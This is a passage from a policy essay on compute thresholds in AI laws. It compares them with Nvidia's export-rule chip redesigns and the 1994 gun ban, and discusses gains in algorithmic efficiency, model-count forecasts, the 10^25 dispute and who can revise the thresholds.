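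The export rule had the same weakness as the 1994 features test. It covered only chips that met both conditions, as the 1994 test covered only rifles with two features, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing a chip that failed whichever condition mattered less to its customers. Link speed matters when thousands of chips train a model together, but good engineers can work around slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by designing the model and its software to send less data between chips. By the usual formula, V3 took about 3.3×10^24 operations, which is below every general threshold in the AI laws, yet it was among the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024. The export rule, rather than a compute threshold, helps explain the low figure.

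In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the rule's condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip, and the A800 and H800 became subject to licensing. It also restricted chips with lower scores if they had enough processing power per square millimeter, to stop companies from building large systems out of small, efficient chips. In December Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff to keep it useful for AI, she would restrict it the next day.

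Nvidia still designed another chip, the H20, which has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The new rule's lower tier began at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is just under the 2,400 and 3.2 limits, which is very hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

This time Nvidia had to cut performance much more. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing score, so it is a poor chip for training large models. But the rule didn't limit memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the original H100. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed for inference, when a trained model answers questions, so the H20 was well suited to inference just as it was becoming more important. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. That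 summer the government agreed to let sales resume.

### What avoidance costs

Nvidia's chips show how the price of avoidance rises as a rule gets closer to what makes a product useful:

| Product | What it lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Colt Match Target | Flash suppressor, threaded barrel, bayonet lug | Rate of fire, detachable magazine, pistol grip |
| Nvidia A800 | A third of the A100's link speed | All of its processing score |
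| Nvidia H800 | More than half of the H100's link speed | Its speed at AI arithmetic |
| Nvidia H20 | About 85% of the H100's processing score | Its link speed, with more and faster memory |
| A model distilled to a tenth of the compute | Probably some capability, and independence from a teacher model | Much of the teacher's capability |
| A model with a tenth of the training compute and 27 times the inference compute | Cheap and quick answers | Similar performance on tasks that reward long reasoning |

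A rifle costs no more to make without a flash hider. A developer that trains with less compute has to make up for the lost capability, either by using another company's model or by spending more on every answer. Both options cost money but get cheaper as techniques improve, whereas Colt's full saving was available on the first day. Developers also pay some of these costs willingly, since distilled models are cheap to run and customers will pay more for models that reason well.

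Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to stay below a threshold than AI developers have now. A developer whose model is over California's threshold has to publish a report, whereas Nvidia would have lost most of its sales to China and the other restricted countries without a redesign. Those countries had been bringing in a fifth to a quarter of its data-center revenue. To keep those sales, Nvidia engineered three chips for one market in about a year and accepted a large loss of performance in the last one.

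## Whether a legal threshold can be kept up to date

Nvidia's redesigned chips led the Commerce Department to rewrite its export rule within a year. A compute threshold would need revising even if no company tried to get under it, because the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations, and how unusual such a model is, change every year. As developers spend more on training, more models cross the threshold, and as methods improve, the models below it get better. The 1994 ban's features test went out of date only because makers redesigned their guns, since a bayonet mount made a rifle no more dangerous in 2004 than it had in 1994.

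### More models cross the line

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the largest training runs go from 10^26 operations to 10^27 in about 17 months. Smaller developers later cross any fixed threshold too, partly because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49 percent more chip performance each year since 2023. If that continued for two years, Heim and Koessler's $7 million estimate for the cost of 10^25 operations would fall to about $3 million.

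Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the line but could not rule out. A 2025 forecast based on Epoch AI's database simulated how training compute would be distributed across future releases, and projected 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In May 2025 Epoch AI itself forecast 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

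CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026. Either the forecast was too high or developers now publish too little for an accurate count, and the second explanation seems at least partly right. Epoch AI often has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 operations, but the Epoch AI estimates CSIS used the following year put it above 10^26.

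If the forecasts are roughly right, a law that covered a handful of models when it passed will cover dozens within a few years, and many of those will be far behind the leading models.

### The same capability takes less compute

Suppose that models first become able to give expert-level help with a pathogen at 10^26 operations, and that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year. After one year, a developer needs 3.3×10^25 operations to reach the same ability. After two years it needs:

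10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1×10^25

California's threshold covers the original model but not the later one, although they are equally dangerous. About a month after that, the compute needed to train an equally dangerous model falls below the EU's threshold too.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied pre-training in models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. More recent estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, gets 16-fold or 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per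 Year* (2025), depending on how it averages the data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6-fold if developers keep the same data and model size.

| Yearly improvement | Estimate | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 3.9×10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 2024 paper by Ho and others | 1.1×10^25 | 2.1 years |
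| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3.9×10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

MIRI's method comes closest to what a regulator needs, because it tracks the least compute that any developer has used to reach a given score. But it fits trend lines to very few models, and Epoch AI warns that similar exercises have produced absurd results, including an estimated 30,000-fold improvement per year. Gundlach's figure is probably too low for legal purposes, since developers are also free to use better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the improvement.

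These rates may also not hold for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, argues that a few innovations account for much of the measured gain and that they help more as compute grows. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If this pattern continued at larger scales, some of the measured progress would depend on the leading developers continuing to scale up, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall more slowly as that amount shrank. The largest of those experiments used 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold, so applying the pattern near the threshold is a long extrapolation.

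The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which published the pre-training loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organization METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This doesn't mean that compute thresholds now go out of date seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and only better methods let a developer train a model of a given quality with less compute than the threshold.

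The sudden change has more ordinary explanations. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall is a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also quotes a METR commenter who thinks efficiency gains, more than added compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that is right, the threefold rate in the example is probably too slow for 2026.

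### Raise the number or lower it

Legislators who want a law to cover only a few leading developers have to raise its compute threshold as training runs grow, but they have to lower it as methods improve if they want the law to keep covering a given danger.

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments that prohibit training above a compute threshold must lower it once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. He thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, so he would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since a government can't make researchers forget a method.

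Legislators could instead write a threshold that adjusts itself, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In the forecast that projected 165 models above 10^25, such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep regulators' workload manageable, but the threshold would rise with the largest runs while the compute needed for any particular dangerous skill fell.

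In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods lower the loss just as extra compute does, so efficient training would not exempt a model from these limits as it can from a compute threshold.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but he sees several drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. In the OpenAI data, for example, GPT-5.2 has about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, according to Mowshowitz, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated them as equals.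 Loss also varies with the test text and with how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies, whereas an operation is the same unit everywhere.

### The dispute over 10^25

Whether to raise or lower the threshold became a political argument in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked with a reported threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked in a post, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

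David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. The leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argued that the rule would favor established companies because smaller ones would find compliance costs harder to absorb.

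The 10^27 figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6×10^26 operations, and that model is nearly two years old. He is also right that a threshold of 10^25 covers more than the largest companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, including start-ups such as Mistral and Inflection. Twelve developers worldwide is far fewer than most of Silicon Valley, but the threshold could eventually cover that many if $3 million buys enough compute and the price keeps falling.

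The case for the lower number depends on what a model trained with 10^25 operations can now do. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a developer that used the leaders' methods with a hundredth of their compute would be about 17 months behind them. Sacks gives the gap in operations, which makes it sound much larger. If the best models of mid-2025 were dangerous enough to need oversight, a model that matches them today needs it too, whoever trained it. If they weren't, a threshold of 10^25 is too low for now.

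Legislators can address the objection about cost without raising the threshold. A revenue test like California's, or a presumption that developers can rebut, as in the EU, would spare most start-ups the full burden. However, a revenue test would also spare a small company whose model was dangerous.

### Who can change the number

An agency can usually change a number faster than a legislature can, but the existing AI rules and bills give officials very different powers.

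| Rule | Who can change the definition | In which direction | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | Three months for objections, which they can extend to six, after the Commission adopts the change |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Either | However long a new bill takes |
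| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Commerce Department official | Up only | At least 180 days after the final rule |
| 2023 executive order | Commerce Department | Either | However long the department needs |
| 1994 features test | Congress | Either | However long a new law takes |
| 1968 import test for guns | Executive branch | Either | However long officials need |

The Commission has the most useful power for keeping a threshold up to date. The AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make this necessary. It does so by delegated act, a rule that EU legislators have authorized the Commission to issue and can veto. It can also designate individual models, so it doesn't have to change the threshold to deal with one unexpected case.

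California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. Any change would require the legislature to pass another bill and the governor to sign it, and the history of SB 1047 suggests that neither step is guaranteed.

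The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require an under secretary of commerce to review the compute threshold at least every two years and publish the result. The threshold is meant to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, and the under secretary would have to take gains in algorithmic efficiency into account. Such gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the under secretary raise it. If methods improved threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at enactment would take about 6×10^24 two and a half years later, and only Congress could bring it back under the law. States couldn't fill the gap because the bill would override their rules on catastrophic risk.

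Even upward changes would lag. Two years between reviews and 180 days before a new rule takes effect add up to about two and a half years, not counting the time to write the rule and hear public comment. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would be about 56 times bigger by then.

The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department more discretion by directing it to set the reporting conditions and update them regularly. The order lasted less than 15 months. A definition that officials can revise quickly is easier to keep current, but if it depends on an executive order, the next president can revoke it in a day.

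### The gun law's study and expiry date

The 1994 act had no mechanism for updating its features test, and the Clinton administration could tighten the rules in 1998 only for imports. As other safeguards, Congress required a study of the law's effects and set the law to expire ten years after enactment, but both came too early.

The attorney general had to start the study 12 months after enactment and report by March 1997, when exempt magazines were still plentiful. The law expired automatically in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Judging by the evidence from Virginia, the supply of exempt magazines was starting to run down at about that time.

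Reviews could be more useful to legislators for a compute threshold than for the 1994 ban, because legislators can learn much of what they need to know before any harm occurs. In a few months, a regulator can count the models above the threshold and test the best ones below it. That would show whether the definition is current, which the 1994 act's study was not designed to find out. An AI law's effect on catastrophes will be at least as hard to measure as the ban's effect on mass shootings, because catastrophes are even rarer.

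An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider an old threshold, but it also means the law lapses if they do nothing. Without an expiry date, the old threshold stays in force until they change it. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.7×10^21 in 2036, which is below every threshold in current AI laws and bills, including the EU's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.
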